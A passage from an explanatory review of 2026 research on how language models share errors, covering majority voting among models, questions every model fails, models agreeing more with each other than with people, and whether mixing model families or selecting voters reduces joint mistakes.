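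Many of these items are ambiguous, which could make any group of readers err on the same ones. But Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to about 5.8 independent judges on these items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Donghwan Kim, 2026) includes the closest test to reading comprehension. One of its three datasets, MuSiQue, has questions that require facts from several paragraphs, mixed with distractor paragraphs. Among all 1,140 possible groups of three from 20 models, the group's vote beat its strongest member in only seven, or 0.6%. On the other two datasets, which are multiple-choice, the vote beat the strongest member in 10% and 5% of groups.

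In every one of these groups, a weaker member was right on some question that the strongest got wrong. But on MuSiQue, the two weaker members outvoted a correct answer from the strongest about four times as often as they corrected a wrong one. Comparing the vote with the strongest member is a strict test, because the study picked that member after seeing the results. When the study instead picked it on half of the questions and tested on the other half, the vote beat it in 3.4% of the MuSiQue groups.

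Voting among models cannot help when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). On 79 science questions with answer options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed on ten of them. With enough models, at least one is likely to guess the right option, so multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all the models share.

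Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 sorted 100 examples of students' difficulties in maths tutoring. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 to 0.78 between each pair of models but 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the human consensus. The models' majority label had a kappa of 0.57 with the human consensus, no better than the best single model.

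### Whether mixing models helps

An obvious remedy is to choose models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the shares of false claims that two checkers accept, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

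$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two checkers each accept 25% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 13.0% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but making each checker slightly more accurate, so that it accepts 20% of false claims, reduces it to 9.8%. Improving the checkers' accuracy can therefore help more than making their errors less correlated.

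Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, mostly by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Kohli likewise found that models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than models from different developers, and each of the three most similar pairs joined models from two different developers.

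Mixing models works better when they are about equally good. Chen compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the best of them. The mixed groups scored 2.7 points higher on average and did better in all 60 ways of dividing the data. On a set of maths problems where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

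*Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) reports a larger gain. A vote among different models scored 91.9% on legal questions, compared with 87.2% for the best vote among differently prompted copies of one model. Pairs of models from different families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, and pairs from the same family on 11.4%. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that errors are independent, since a weak model and a strong one will also disagree often. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) ran the same multi-step procedure with a mixed group of models and with the group's best member alone. The mixed group was more accurate, which the paper attributes to the differences between its models.

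Choosing carefully which models vote can also help. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) added models one at a time according to how much new information each provided about the right answer. Their groups consistently beat those chosen by other methods for the same number of queries. But the gain may be small. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of all twelve models on medical questions scored 88.0%, compared with 88.3% for the best model alone. The best group of four, chosen after the results were known, scored only 89.4%, at about three times the cost of the best model.

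Some evidence suggests that strong models need not fail alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared errors on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best models in the test. A group of much weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found the opposite trend, and the result for strong models here rests on a single pair.

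Differences between models also seem to help when one trains another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes beforehand. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after they controlled for the gap in accuracy. They did not experimentally vary similarity while keeping ability fixed, so the result doesn't show that the differences caused the improvement.

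Even very different models will fail together if they all receive the same incomplete input. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) had four systems search company filings for financial thresholds in loan agreements. Other language models then read a sample of the filings in full. In 220 of the sampled cases, all four systems had agreed that the filing stated no threshold, but the models that read the full filings found a threshold in 16 of them. None of these 16 errors came from the systems overlooking a clause in the text they were given, so adding a fifth model to the vote would not have helped unless it saw more of the filing.
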